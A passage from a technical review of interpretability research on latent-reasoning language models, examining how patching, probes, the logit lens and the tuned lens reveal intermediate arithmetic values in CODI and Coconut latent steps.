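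Cywinski and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They chose ten combinations of numbers to fill their 20 templates. For each prompt, they overwrote one latent vector and measured accuracy, using three kinds of replacement:

- the average vector from other prompts with the same intermediate values,
- the average vector from other prompts with different intermediate values,
- a random vector.

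Averaging removes most of what is particular to any one story and keeps what the prompts have in common.

At the third and fifth positions, averages from prompts with the same values left accuracy unchanged, while averages from prompts with different values lowered it notably. So accuracy depends on information in these two vectors that is tied to the numbers in the problem and carries over from one story to another. At the other positions, neither kind of average made a difference. Those vectors may still do something useful, but it can't depend much on the numbers. Cywinski and colleagues suggest that they carry out general mathematical processing.

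Replacing the last two latent vectors with random ones didn't lower accuracy either. Cywinski and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model needs no further latent vectors once it has processed the second intermediate value. The seventh vector couldn't have affected accuracy, because the model never feeds it back, so only the result for the sixth is informative. That result agrees with the finding that the sixth iteration adds nothing.

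The swaps don't fully establish that the model relies on 8 and 16. There are only ten combinations of numbers, so the prompts that share 8 and 16 with the team problem may mostly be different stories with the same starting numbers, 3, 5 and 2. Their average vector would then carry traces of the starting numbers as well as the intermediate values, and the test couldn't show which of them the model needs.

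### Changing 16 and predicting the new answer

The next experiment addresses much of this difficulty because Cywinski and colleagues could predict a particular wrong answer. They computed average vectors for specific second-step values and put them in the fifth position of other problems.

Suppose the replacement vector stands for 12. If the model uses this number in the team problem, it should add it to the 8 it already has and answer 20. The 12 could come from a problem in which a group of 2 recruits 4 more members, and then each member recruits 2. The intermediate values in that problem are 6 and 12, and the answer is 18. The model would answer 18 if the vector carried over the other problem's answer, and still answer 24 if the vector had no influence. To answer 20, it needs both the 8 from the team problem and the 12 from the other one.

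Cywinski and colleagues counted the original and predicted answers under five conditions:

1. They left the model alone.
2. They replaced the fifth vector with an average from prompts with the same template.
3. They replaced it with an average from prompts with different templates.
4. They replaced the vector and also the residual stream at every layer of the fifth position.
5. They replaced the vector with a random one.

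Without an intervention, the model almost never gave the predicted answer. All three ways of inserting a new value made that answer significantly more common, and much more common than inserting a random vector did, so the change isn't just due to damage to the model. The insertions also worked with different templates, which shows that the model can use the value outside the story it came from.

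This is the study's best evidence that the number in the fifth vector affects the answer as the written solution would suggest. It doesn't show how the model computes that number or adds it to 8.

The model still did not give the predicted answer very often. Cywinski and colleagues point out that they changed only one vector, while the question still implied the original answer.

cds-jb ran a test that seems to give the opposite result. Replacing all six latent vectors with those from another GSM8k problem lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 44.2%, which is worse than deleting them altogether. But the model gave the other problem's answer only 1.1% of the time, about as often as by coincidence. cds-jb concludes that foreign latent vectors disrupt the calculation without redirecting it.

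The two results are compatible, because cds-jb looked only for the other problem's final answer. If the latent vectors hold intermediate values and the model uses the question in its prompt for the last step, a swap should usually produce an answer that belongs to neither problem. cds-jb didn't count such answers, and with two unrelated questions it would often be unclear which answer to predict.

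### Blurring the numbers in the question

Cywinski and colleagues then asked whether the latent vectors are enough when the model can't get the numbers from the question. They had noticed that the model partly computes the intermediate values, and even the final answer, while still reading the prompt. Both the logit lens and a comparison with the tokens' embeddings showed signs of these numbers at prompt positions.

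To block this route, they made 50 versions of each template with different numbers and averaged the model's internal activations over them. The average keeps the story's structure but blurs the numbers. For the team problem, the model would still have the information that a team grows in two rounds, but not that it starts with 3 people. Given only the averaged activations, the model almost never answered correctly.

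They then put latent vectors back in while the prompt stayed blurred:

| Latent vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal model, with the numbers in the prompt intact | about 55% |
| The problem's original vectors | about 20% |
| Averages from other prompts with the same intermediate values | about 20% |
| Averages from other prompts with different intermediate values | no recovery |

The original vectors did no better than averages of vectors from other prompts with the same intermediate values. Cywinski and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the intermediate values in the latent vectors, since little else in the averaged vectors relates to the problem. In the test, the model also sometimes reached the right answer from these vectors without the numbers in the question.

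They do so in a little over a third of the cases that the model normally gets right. In the team problem, the last step needs only 8 and 16, so two good latent vectors should be enough. Other templates may need one of the original numbers again for the last step, and the blurred prompt would then block that step even if the latent vectors were perfect.

The 20% doesn't measure how often the model relies on its latent vectors in normal use. As an estimate of that, it could be too low, because averaged activations are unlike those that occurred in training and may disrupt the model in other ways. It could also be too high, because a model that has lost access to the prompt might use the latent vectors more than it normally would.

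### Two routes to the answer

Other experiments support the idea that the question and the latent steps both feed into the answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* found that the last number in the question reached the answer position fairly directly. When the researchers corrupted that number, restoring the latent positions recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the answer position after the second of three layers recovered all of it. The model combined this number with the intermediate value only at the end.

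Aswal and colleagues compared the two routes in a CODI model based on GPT-2 small, using GSM8k problems. They patched vectors from the model's run on one problem into its run on another problem with a different answer, and scored each patch by how far it moved the output probabilities towards those of the first problem.

Restoring the question's positions recovered much of the original output. Restoring a single latent position recovered little, but restoring all the latent positions together recovered the most, even though the question still came from the wrong problem. This helps explain why changing only the fifth vector had a limited effect in the December 2025 study. The model still had the original question and the earlier latent positions, all of which pointed to the old answer.

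A model that can answer either directly or with latent steps can also do fairly well when it has to answer directly. Cywinski and colleagues trained one version of the model to do both, and on GSM8k it scored only about five percentage points lower without latent steps.

### How far the findings extend

Cywinski and colleagues consider the fixed templates a key limitation. Every problem had exactly two intermediate values, so they knew what to look for and could learn where to find it. They leave open what happens when the steps are ambiguous or don't involve numbers. Longer problems may also give less complete readings. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, the small models usually showed every intermediate value on problems with two or three steps, but only the last one or two on problems with four or more.

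It is also unclear whether the findings hold for larger models and harder tasks. Experiments in which cds-jb deleted and swapped latent vectors suggest that the middle ones still matter most in an 8-billion-parameter model, but cds-jb didn't publish lens readings. The numbers might be harder to read in that model, or it might store them differently.

The training method may matter even more. Cywinski and colleagues chose CODI partly because they think its latent vectors are only weakly biased towards natural language, but they acknowledge that learning from written solutions may still have made the vectors easier to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise the same concern about their own readings of Coconut and CODI. They suggest studying models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), where the logit lens may work less well.

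## How is a longer calculation spread over the latent steps?

In CODI models based on GPT-2 small, the logit lens tends to show a result in every other latent vector and a meaningless token in between. Other latent reasoning models don't reliably follow this pattern. On chains of four or more steps, the middle results often can't be read at all, even when the model answers correctly.

### Results and operands in the original CODI model

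For each latent vector, Shen and colleagues listed the five most likely tokens and the ten tokens that the model attended to most while producing it. In Walt's problem (4×6=24, 4+24=28, 41−28=13), the first latent vector gives 24, the third, fifth and seventh give 28, and the second, fourth and sixth give punctuation.

The model had to add 4 and 24 to get 28. While producing the 28, it attended to the 4 in the question and to the latent position that had produced 24. Shen and colleagues often found a step's operands among the attended tokens. The attention doesn't show the operation itself, so they infer that the layers carry it out.

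These attention lists are weaker evidence than the decoded tokens. In *neverix's shortform*, neverix reproduced the lists after learning from one of the paper's authors that the attention is averaged over all layers and heads. Such an average can't show which head fetches which number, or whether the number affects the result. Walt's problem also contains only three numbers, and all three appear in the list for the vector that gives 24, though the 4 and the 6 come before the 41, which this step doesn't need.

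Decoding got steadily less reliable as problems got longer. The match rate for problems with two intermediate results was 83.9%, between the rates for one and three given in the previous section.

Shen and colleagues then asked whether the readable numbers explain CODI's accuracy. They trained ordinary GPT-2 models to write only what the lens shows, for example "20, 7, 27", and then the answer. These models solved 34.0% of GSM8k problems, or 35.7% when the text also included operators. CODI solved 43.7%, and a model that answers directly solved 19.1%. Shen and colleagues conclude that CODI learns more than the intermediate results. That is plausible, but the extra information need not be in the latent vectors, because CODI also trains on fuller written solutions that the comparison models never saw.

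### Storing and computing in turn

*Scratchpad Thinking* (2025), a workshop paper by Sayam Goyal, Brad Peters and colleagues, proposes an explanation for the unreadable vectors. They report that in a CODI model based on GPT-2 small, even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them.

The study combined attention analysis and activation patching with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Interfering with features that represent numbers did the most damage at the storage steps. When the model was forced to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the calculation steps.

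The Llama-based CODI model in the previous section stored its values in the third and fifth vectors, but this apparent conflict may only be a difference in numbering. If the vector from the opening marker is number 0, the third and fifth vectors become numbers 2 and 4, which are even.

*Latent reasoning sprint 1* matches these results. On the public version of the Llama model, it found intermediate results mostly at vectors 2 and 4. At vectors 3 and 5, the entropy was high, meaning the lens spread its probability over many tokens. The post uses this high entropy to explain why replacing the "third and fifth" vectors lowered accuracy in the earlier experiments, but those are apparently vectors 2 and 4 in the post's own numbering, where the numbers were readable.

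neverix counts from one and assigns the roles the other way round. On this account, the odd-numbered vectors compute the results that the lens shows, and the unreadable even-numbered ones store them. In the GPT-2 model, even-numbered positions attend most strongly to the position just before them. When a later step needs a result, it attends to the even-numbered position, not to the one where the result was readable.

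Both accounts may describe the same mechanism, because every latent step has an input and an output. In Walt's problem, the opening marker's position produces a vector that reads as 24. The next position takes in that vector and produces one that reads as an exclamation mark. The 24 has still passed through this position's layers and can leave traces in its keys and values, which later steps can attend to. The same position can therefore appear to hold a meaningless token or a stored 24, depending on whether one looks at its output or its input. This would also explain why swapping the third and fifth vectors changed the Llama model's answers, since each swap changes what the following position stores.

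A simple two-part cycle may not fully describe the latent steps, because steps 3 and 5 should play the same role in it but seem to differ. In *Latent reasoning sprint 2*, a linear probe that separates intermediate results from final answers responded most strongly at step 3, followed by step 5. The word "Therefore" also began to appear only after step 3.

### Models that don't alternate

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the alternation in CODI on GPT-2 small, but not in Coconut, and not clearly in CODI on Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows one of their problems for each model. A dash means that the top token isn't the result of any step.

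| Model | Steps in the solution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI on GPT-2 small | 2×30=60, 60÷4=15, 5×15=75 | 60 | – | 15 | – | 15 | – | 15 |
| Coconut on GPT-2 small | 10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70 | – | 30 | – | – | 40 | – | 70 |
| CODI on Llama 3.2 1B | 23−5=18, 23+18=41, 41×10=410 | – | 41 | 18 | – | 41 | 18 | – |

The GPT-2 version of CODI behaves as it did on Walt's problem. Coconut has its own regular layout, and its results also appear at the second, fifth and seventh vectors in other examples.

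The Llama model's result is the most puzzling. Its second vector gives 41, the total number of medals that two friends have won. The written solution needs the 18 to get this total, but 18 appears only at the third vector. Perhaps the model had already computed both numbers while processing the question, as it partly did on the templated problems. Either way, numbers don't always become readable in the order a person would compute them.

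Aswal and colleagues also saw CODI-like alternation in comparison models without latent training, so the pattern may not come from latent reasoning at all.

### A task with one known chain

Word problems make it hard to say what a model should be computing at each step, because many of them have several valid solutions. Jia Liang and Liangming Pan avoided this in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* by using a task with one prescribed chain of values. The model gets a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and updates a running value $s$:

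$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = (s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1) \bmod 50$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 7, the first update gives 6×9+1=55, which leaves a remainder of 5. The second gives 5×7+1=36, the answer. Liang and Pan call each update a hop, so this is a two-hop problem, and 5 is its only intermediate value.

Liang and Pan trained small CODI models on this rule, with three layers, two attention heads per layer and six latent steps. The written solutions list the running values, and the answer follows a special answer marker. They number the latent positions from one, starting just after the opening marker.

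On two-hop problems, the logit lens gave the intermediate value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at the six latent positions. Linear probes identified it almost perfectly from 50 possible values. So this CODI model doesn't alternate between readable and unreadable positions either.

The last input, 7 in the example, takes the more direct route described in the previous section. Probes couldn't decode it at the latent positions, but they decoded it almost perfectly at the closing marker and about 85% of the time at the answer marker. Several attention heads at the answer marker attended directly to the last input.

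To find out where the answer marker gets the intermediate value, Liang and Pan blocked it from attending to the latent positions and the markers around them. On problems the model normally got right, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%. They then restored access to one of these positions at a time.

A separate test replaced the residual stream at one position with the one from another problem that had the same last input but different intermediate values. For example, if the other problem's inputs are 3, 4 and 7, which give 13 and then 42, a successful swap should change the model's answer from 36 to 42.

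| Position | Accuracy when the answer marker can attend to this position but not the others | Share of swaps that produce the other problem's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Latent 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Latent 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Latent 3 | 94% | – |
| Latent 4 | 80% | – |
| Latent 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Latent 6 | 28% | 0% |
| Closing marker | 4% | 0% |

The two tests measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about the opening marker. The opening marker can't directly supply the information needed at the answer marker, but swapping its vector still changes the answer, probably because the altered vector feeds into all the later latent positions. The reverse happens at the later latent positions. Latent 4 holds a usable copy of the value, but changing a late copy has little effect while the earlier ones remain intact.

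The swaps alone can't show whether the latent positions carry the 13 or the finished answer, 42. The patching results in the previous section suggest they carry the 13. If the latent positions held a finished answer that the model uses, restoring them would have helped when the last input was wrong, but it never did. When the second input was wrong, restoring the opening marker after the second layer repaired every answer, while restoring latent 1 repaired about 80% and restoring latent 2 about 70%.

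Together, the tests show that the model forms the intermediate value at the opening marker and the first latent positions, then keeps copies of it. It does the final step only at the answer marker, after latent reasoning has ended.

Three-hop problems work similarly. With a fourth input of 3, the example continues to 36×3+1=109, which leaves 9. The first intermediate value (5) becomes readable early in the latent steps, and the second (36) is easiest to read at the closing marker. When Liang and Pan corrupted one of the first two inputs, restoring early latent positions helped most. Restoring the closing marker helped most when they corrupted the third input, and restoring the answer marker helped most when they corrupted the fourth.

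This order is good evidence of step-by-step computation, but not every model showed it. Liang and Pan found the full pattern in most of the random seeds and small architectures they tried. In the other runs, only the second intermediate value was readable.

### Longer chains lose their middle

In problems with four or more hops, only the last one or two intermediate values remain readable. In a five-hop problem, for example, the lens may show $s_4$ at the early latent positions and $s_5$ towards the end, but not $s_2$ or $s_3$. Even with 31 hops, the model forms the last intermediate value and combines it with the last input at the answer marker.

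Adding latent steps, layers or heads didn't make the missing middle values appear in the readings. On 31-hop problems, Liang and Pan varied the number of latent steps from 1 to 20, layers from two to seven and heads from two to eight, and the readings stayed much the same.

Liang and Pan think that the model doesn't need the middle values because the task throws away much of the information in them. Suppose an input is 25. The next running value is then 1 if the current one is even and 26 if it is odd, so nothing else about the earlier chain matters. Two inputs can even erase the past completely. If the running value is $s$ and the next inputs are 10 and 5, the result is

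$$5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6,$$

which leaves 6 whatever $s$ was. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose some information in this way. A model can therefore get many answers right by tracking a rough summary of the early chain and the last few updates exactly.

With a prime number in place of 50, no update loses information, and the model has to keep track of the whole chain. Liang and Pan compared models trained with different numbers (moduli) on chains of up to 32 inputs:

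| Modulus | Written steps | CODI | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100.0% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 46 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 48 | 100.0% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 49 | 100.0% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

With 41, CODI rarely found the answer, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. The results for 46 and 49 also fit the explanation. Neither is prime, but with 46 most of the lossy updates only merge running values in pairs, and with 49 only 6 of the 48 possible inputs cause any loss.

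The table also shows that with a modulus of 50, CODI gets fewer than half of the problems right, while a model that writes out its steps gets all of them. The average lens readings include problems that CODI got wrong, so some values may be missing because the calculation failed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes used only correctly answered problems and still didn't reliably find the middle values.

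Liang and Pan repeated the experiment without modular arithmetic. They used 50 abstract states and eight fixed rules for moving between them, and controlled how many of the rules lose information. On five-hop problems, the whole chain was readable when all eight rules were lossy, only the end of it when some were, and none of it when all were lossless. On two to four hops, the whole chain was readable even with lossless rules. The length at which the middle values disappear therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model and how much earlier information it can discard and still reach the right answer.

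Training on written steps also affects whether intermediate values are readable. On the 31-hop problems, the last intermediate value was still readable after Liang and Pan removed the distillation term, which pulls the student's hidden state towards the teacher's. It was no longer readable once they also stopped training the model to write out the running values. This supports the suspicion that latent reasoning is readable partly because the models learn from written solutions.

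### What a missing value can mean

When the lens doesn't show an intermediate value, the model may not have computed it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example in which Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The reference solution computes 36 for Monic, adds Bo's 40 to get 76, computes 46 for Rani, and adds this to get a total of 122. In their Coconut model, the lens shows 36, 46 and 122, but never 76. The model may have added 36, 40 and 46 in one step, which is just as valid.

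The model may also have computed the value somewhere else. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer transformer to answer directly, without latent steps. On five-hop problems, each running value was readable at the position of the next input, so this model did the calculation while reading the question. A search of only the positions after the question would have missed this calculation. A five-layer version showed almost no intermediate values anywhere. Liang and Pan also searched the input positions of their CODI models, but couldn't reliably read the middle values of long chains there either.

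Finally, the value may be present in a form that the lens can't decode. In another of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems, someone recycles cans worth 6 cents and bottles worth 15 cents each week for four weeks. The Coconut model gives 6, 15 and the correct answer, 84, but not the weekly total of 21. However, 210 and 2100 are among the likely tokens at the last vector. We can't tell from the lens whether these are distorted traces of 21 or the model calculated (6+15)×4 in one step.

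Linear probes can find some values that the lens misses, but only if a linear classifier can separate them. The probes' failure on Liang and Pan's long chains therefore makes it less likely that the model stores the middle values, but doesn't rule it out. The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't compute all the middle values exactly, since the task lets it discard much of the early chain.

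Readings also become less complete on longer GSM8k problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions in problems the models answered correctly, allowing numbers from the question as operands. Using GPT-2 small, they found complete solutions for 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step problems with Coconut, and for 85% and 20% with CODI. They attribute the drop to the models' limited capacity to maintain longer chains.

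CODI's layout may contribute to this drop. If only every other vector can hold a result, at most three of the six vectors the model feeds back can do so, while a five-step problem usually has four intermediate values. But some of the drop would occur even if each value stayed equally readable, because the search fails if any value is missing. If the lens found each value nine times out of ten, independently of the others, it would find all four about two-thirds of the time.

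## What does the tuned lens show that the logit lens does not?

On the public CODI model, the tuned lens shows numbers at latent vectors where the logit lens shows nothing readable. In the main example, it shows a 10 for a problem whose answer is 24. Nobody has shown that the model uses these numbers. Larger tests on ordinary language models suggest that the tuned lens is better than the logit lens at predicting a model's output but worse at revealing intermediate values.

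The CODI evidence comes from four 2026 LessWrong posts in which one blogger tried lenses, probes and other tools on the one-billion-parameter Llama model that Cywinski and colleagues had studied. The posts number the latent vectors from zero, so their odd steps 1, 3 and 5 are apparently the second, fourth and sixth vectors in the December 2025 numbering, and their even steps 2, 4 and 6 are the third, fifth and seventh.

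### Several lenses for one model

The blogger used Belrose and colleagues' code to train several tuned lenses. He or she trained the first on ordinary GSM8k text, with three passes over 500 samples, and the others on either all of the latent vectors or a selection of them.

The first post applied these lenses to the team problem, in which 3 members recruit 5 more and each current member then recruits 2. The plain logit lens shows the intermediate values, 8 and 16.

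| What the translators learned from | Readings on the team problem |
|---|---|
| GSM8k text | 10 at the second, fourth and sixth vectors |
| All latent vectors | mostly the last layer's token, repeated in lower layers; the end-of-reasoning marker from the seventh vector onwards |
| Third, fifth and seventh vectors | many words and line breaks |
| Second, fourth and sixth vectors | only numbers, including 10 |
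| Fourth and sixth vectors | no 10 |

The lens trained on all the latent vectors mirrored the last layer, which the blogger suspected was a sign of overfitting. But a successful lens would also mirror the last layer, because its translators are trained to match it. Measuring the match on problems left out of training would help distinguish the two explanations, but the posts don't report this.

The two lenses trained on alternate vectors are more puzzling. On the team problem, the last layer gives numbers at the third and fifth vectors, so a lens trained on those should produce numbers. Instead it produced words, and the lens trained on the vectors in between produced numbers. The vectors may be numbered differently in the training code and in the grids. Or the GSM8k problems used for training may follow a less regular pattern than the team problem, as in the Llama example from Dilgren and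 Wiegreffe.

Entropy also differed between lenses. The logit lens spread its probability over the most tokens and gave sharp predictions only in the last few layers, while the lens trained on text gave the sharpest predictions. Sharp predictions can still be wrong when a translator is applied to positions unlike those it was trained on. All three types of lens showed the high entropy at the fourth and sixth vectors mentioned in the previous section. The text-trained lens also showed 10 at these vectors.

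### What the 10 could mean

The first post gives 10 as the answer to the team problem and concludes that the tuned lens shows a final answer that the logit lens misses. The correct answer is 24, because all 8 members recruit 2 people each. The numbers in the question add up to 10 (3+5+2). Ten is also 5 times 2, the number of people who would join in the second round if only the new members recruited.

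The post doesn't include the model's answer. If the model answered 10, the lens may have picked up the wrong answer before the model wrote it, which would be useful to a monitor. A wrong answer is plausible, since Cywinski and colleagues found that the model often gets such problems wrong even when the logit lens shows the correct intermediate values.

If the model answered 24, the lens missed the answer. The 10 could then be left over from a cruder calculation that the model started while reading the question. It could also come from the lens, because a lens trained on 500 arithmetic problems may favour common numbers through its constants.

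In both cases, the tuned lens did badly at the task it was trained for, which is to predict the last layer's output from lower layers. The two lenses are identical at the last layer, and the logit lens never showed 10 at any layer, so the tuned lens could have shown 10 only at lower layers. It predicted 10 there, but the last layer ranked something else first.

When Cywinski and colleagues swapped these vectors, the model also didn't seem to need number-specific information from them. If a vector held an answer that the model relied on, replacing that vector should have hurt performance somewhat. The vectors could still hold a spare copy of an answer computed elsewhere.

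### Final answers at the wrong steps

The blogger also measured how often each lens had the answer among its top tokens, and the text-trained lens had the highest rate. For every lens, the rate was highest at the third and fifth vectors, whereas the 10 had appeared at the second, fourth and sixth.

The second post tried every cutoff from the top one token to the top ten, and the peaks stayed at the third and fifth vectors, so a generous cutoff can't explain the mismatch. A simpler explanation is that the 10 came from one problem and the rates from many. The 10 may also not be an answer, in which case there is no mismatch.

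It is also unclear what the rates measure, because the posts sometimes call them final answer detection and sometimes intermediate answer detection. If they count intermediate values, the peaks repeat what the logit lens had already shown. Detecting final answers would be a new result, but it would need a baseline. A final answer can coincide with an intermediate value or a number in the question, and a lens that tends to return common numbers will sometimes be right by chance. Checking the same readings against the answers to other problems would show how often this happens.

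The second post's linear probe responded most strongly at the fourth and sixth vectors, which seems to support the other set, but a high final-answer score may mean only that a vector doesn't resemble an intermediate value. The probe classifies every vector as either a final answer or an intermediate value, even if the vector holds neither. The training data were also unbalanced, with about four intermediate values for every final answer.

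The blogger took the peaks at the even steps as support for the hypothesis in *Scratchpad Thinking* that these steps store numbers. The blogger had become more cautious about the tuned lens by the third post, after trying another problem. The answer did not appear consistently at any one layer or position, and its appearance at the odd steps might have been specific to the team problem. The blogger suggested that the tuned lens may only be good for seeing potential outputs.

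### Double the answer, or ten less

The other problem concerns a company with 600 employees. Of these, 30% get a promotion and 10% get a bonus, and the question is how many get neither. The intended solution is

$$600 \times 0.3 = 180, \qquad 600 \times 0.1 = 60, \qquad 600 - 180 - 60 = 360.$$

At the first two vectors, the tuned lens showed 720 and 350 instead of 360. The blogger calls these approximations, since 720 is twice 360 and 350 is 10 less than 360. The blogger also checked that neither number was among the most common answers in the lens's training data, so the lens probably didn't produce them just because they were common there.

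That check is useful, but it doesn't show that the lens was close to the answer. If doubling counts as an approximation, then presumably so does halving, or adding or subtracting a round number, so many numbers would pass. Neither 720 nor 350 is a step in the solution above, and only 350 is numerically close to 360.

The posts give only this one example. One could test the idea by defining "close" in advance and comparing the lens's numbers with the right answer and with the answers to other problems of similar size. If the lens tracks a rough estimate, its numbers should be closer on average to the right answer than to the others.

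### "Therefore" and the choice of training vectors

The second post also looks at "Therefore", a word that often introduces the conclusion of a written solution. It first appeared at the fifth vector and became more common up to the seventh. The blogger interprets this as the model committing to an answer at the fourth vector and signaling it at the sixth. That could explain why random replacements of the last two vectors didn't lower accuracy in the December 2025 experiments.

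The lens may cause at least part of this pattern. When the blogger trained a lens on the sixth vector alone, or on the second and sixth, "Therefore" also appeared at the second and fourth vectors. In the third post, a lens trained only on the fourth vector showed the word only at the second, fourth and sixth. The model was the same each time, so these differences must come from the translators. The blogger acknowledges that the spikes from the sixth-vector lens could result from overfitting.

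Even a stable "Therefore" would be hard to interpret. The model has also learned to write solutions, so near the end of one it could naturally predict a word that introduces a conclusion, whether or not it has settled on an answer. The blogger proposed patching the relevant vectors to see whether accuracy changed, but the posts don't report a result.

A lens trained on the latent vectors failed at ordinary text positions, and even at latent positions it seemed to work less well than the lens trained on text. The blogger concludes that latent vectors stay close to the geometry of ordinary text.

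That is possible, but then the transfer should work reasonably well in both directions. The text-trained lens was also "better" mainly in that it showed answers more often, which the translators weren't trained to do. If the last layer at a latent position gives a line break, the better-trained lens should show the line break, and it will score worse on this comparison as a result.

### Skipping ahead

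In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues say that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the model's output, which is a more general reason to be careful with it. They find it less useful than either the logit lens or their own Jacobian lens for inspecting a model's internal computation.

In the clearest arithmetic example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked to work out 3²−2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The logit lens shows nine and then seven in the upper layers. The tuned lens shows nine only at lower ranks in some layers, because predictions of the next piece of the copied text take the top ranks. On a prompt containing a protein sequence, the tuned lens shows the next letter of the sequence, and on a poem it shows whitespace.

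Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses at one position in each prompt, using the six kinds of prompts described earlier. They scored each lens on the share of intermediate concepts that it ranked among its top $k$ tokens in any layer, over a range of values of $k$. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six kinds.

The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two kinds of prompts, poetry and word association. In these prompts, the next token at the chosen position was a line break or a full stop, which carries no information about the hidden concept. A lens trained to predict that token is unlikely to show anything else.

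The same problem can arise at CODI's latent positions, where the last layer often produces punctuation or a marker. This is consistent with the output of the lens trained on all the latent vectors, which repeated the last layer's tokens and the end-of-reasoning marker.

Skipping ahead doesn't explain the 10 so easily. The translators learn to predict the last layer's output at the same position, not the answer the model writes several positions later. In the team problem, that output is 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. A lens that skipped ahead perfectly would show 8 in every layer of the third vector and 16 in every layer of the fifth, so it would never show 10.

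Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the directions that the lenses associate with a concept affect the model's output. On questions with a hidden intermediate step, they removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed them about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's. In models of three sizes, swapping one intermediate concept for another also produced the expected change in the answer more often with the Jacobian lens.

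The tuned lens beat both other lenses on only one measure, agreement with the model's own next-token prediction, where it led at every layer. The Jacobian lens did worst on this measure at most layers. So how well a lens predicts the output is a poor guide to how well it reveals the steps leading to that output.

These tests used large commercial models that predict a word at every position, and the Jacobian lens was Gurnee and colleagues' own method. Two later papers, *Understanding AI from the Inside* and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), repeat the criticism of the tuned lens, but both cite Gurnee and colleagues for it. The result is probably relevant to CODI because the training target is the same, but nobody has run this comparison on latent vectors.

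### How much training does a tuned lens need?

The blogger's lenses also had very little training data: 500 GSM8k problems with solutions, at roughly 200 tokens each, or about 100,000 tokens in total. Hong and colleagues used about 65 million tokens of general text per model in their September 2026 study, following Belrose and colleagues' recipe.

For the Llama CODI model, each translator has a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers plus a constant, or about 4.2 million learned values. The lenses trained on latent vectors were probably trained on even less data. The posts don't give their sample size, but 500 problems would provide only 500 examples of the fourth vector. These can cover at most 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, so the training data would contain no information about the rest. Such a lens might well fail at other positions.

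Hong and colleagues studied whether a model's written reasoning matches what it does internally, using three ordinary models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. One of their tasks uses two-step questions, such as who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is, where the intermediate step is Justin Bieber. They looked for this name with a linear probe and, as a second check, with a tuned lens.

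The two tools agreed on 86% to 92% of questions, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that most of this agreement comes from questions where both tools found nothing. The probe found the intermediate name in only 11% to 21% of cases, so a tool that never found the name would have agreed with it 79% to 89% of the time.

They also used a lenient criterion, counting the name as present if its first token ranked among the top 100 in any layer at either of two positions. A name still counts as found if output predictions have pushed it down to rank 60, which may be why the tuned lens could be useful to them even though Gurnee and colleagues found it poor at showing intermediate steps. But checking dozens of layers at two positions also gives a name many chances to reach the top 100 by accident.

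Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make their written reasoning agree with the probe's readings. Because the models could have just learned to score well on the probe, the researchers also measured agreement with the tuned lens. The table shows the results for the method with the largest gains on this task, as measured by the probe. A score of 1 means perfect agreement between the written reasoning and the tool's reading.

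| Model | Score with the probe, before and after | Score with the tuned lens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.467 → 0.587 | 0.513 → 0.587 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.511 → 0.712 | 0.390 → 0.484 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.448 → 0.689 | 0.450 → 0.516 |

All three models also improved when measured with the tuned lens, but the gains were clearly smaller, and less than half as large for Qwen and Gemma. This is a sensible use of the tuned lens because its translators were trained without task labels. But the study doesn't report logit lens results for the same questions, so we can't tell whether the translators added anything.

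More training data may not solve the underlying problem. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes tuned lenses trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers wanted to know at which layer of Gemma 2 2B to add a vector to push the output towards a target. For each lens, they picked the layer where it decoded the target best, then compared that layer with the best of all 26.

The plain logit lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five types of task, while the tuned lens matched it only for geography. For analogies, the tuned lens pointed to layer 21 instead of layer 24, and adding the vector at layer 21 had only 8% of the effect it had at the best layer. For arithmetic, it pointed to a layer where the effect was slightly negative. The tuned lens decoded much more in some middle layers, raising the score for geography at layer 22 from 0.260 to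 0.698, but this didn't make it better for choosing where to intervene.

### Steering the latent steps

In the third post, the blogger tried to change the CODI model's reasoning directly. They averaged the vectors at each latent step over many problems, then subtracted one step's average from another's. Adding this difference to a latent vector should push it from the first step's typical state towards the second's.

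Adding the differences to the latent vectors lowered accuracy. At the later steps, where adding random vectors does little harm, adding the differences worked about as well. The blogger suggests that the averages were too noisy to contain a useful direction. Reading the differences with the logit lens or a tuned lens gave no clear pattern either.

The blogger then did the same with the key-value cache, adding average differences between cached keys and values. Most of these edits did worse than random replacements, but some raised accuracy above the unedited model's. No difference helped in both directions, as one would expect if some directions are useful and their opposites harmful.

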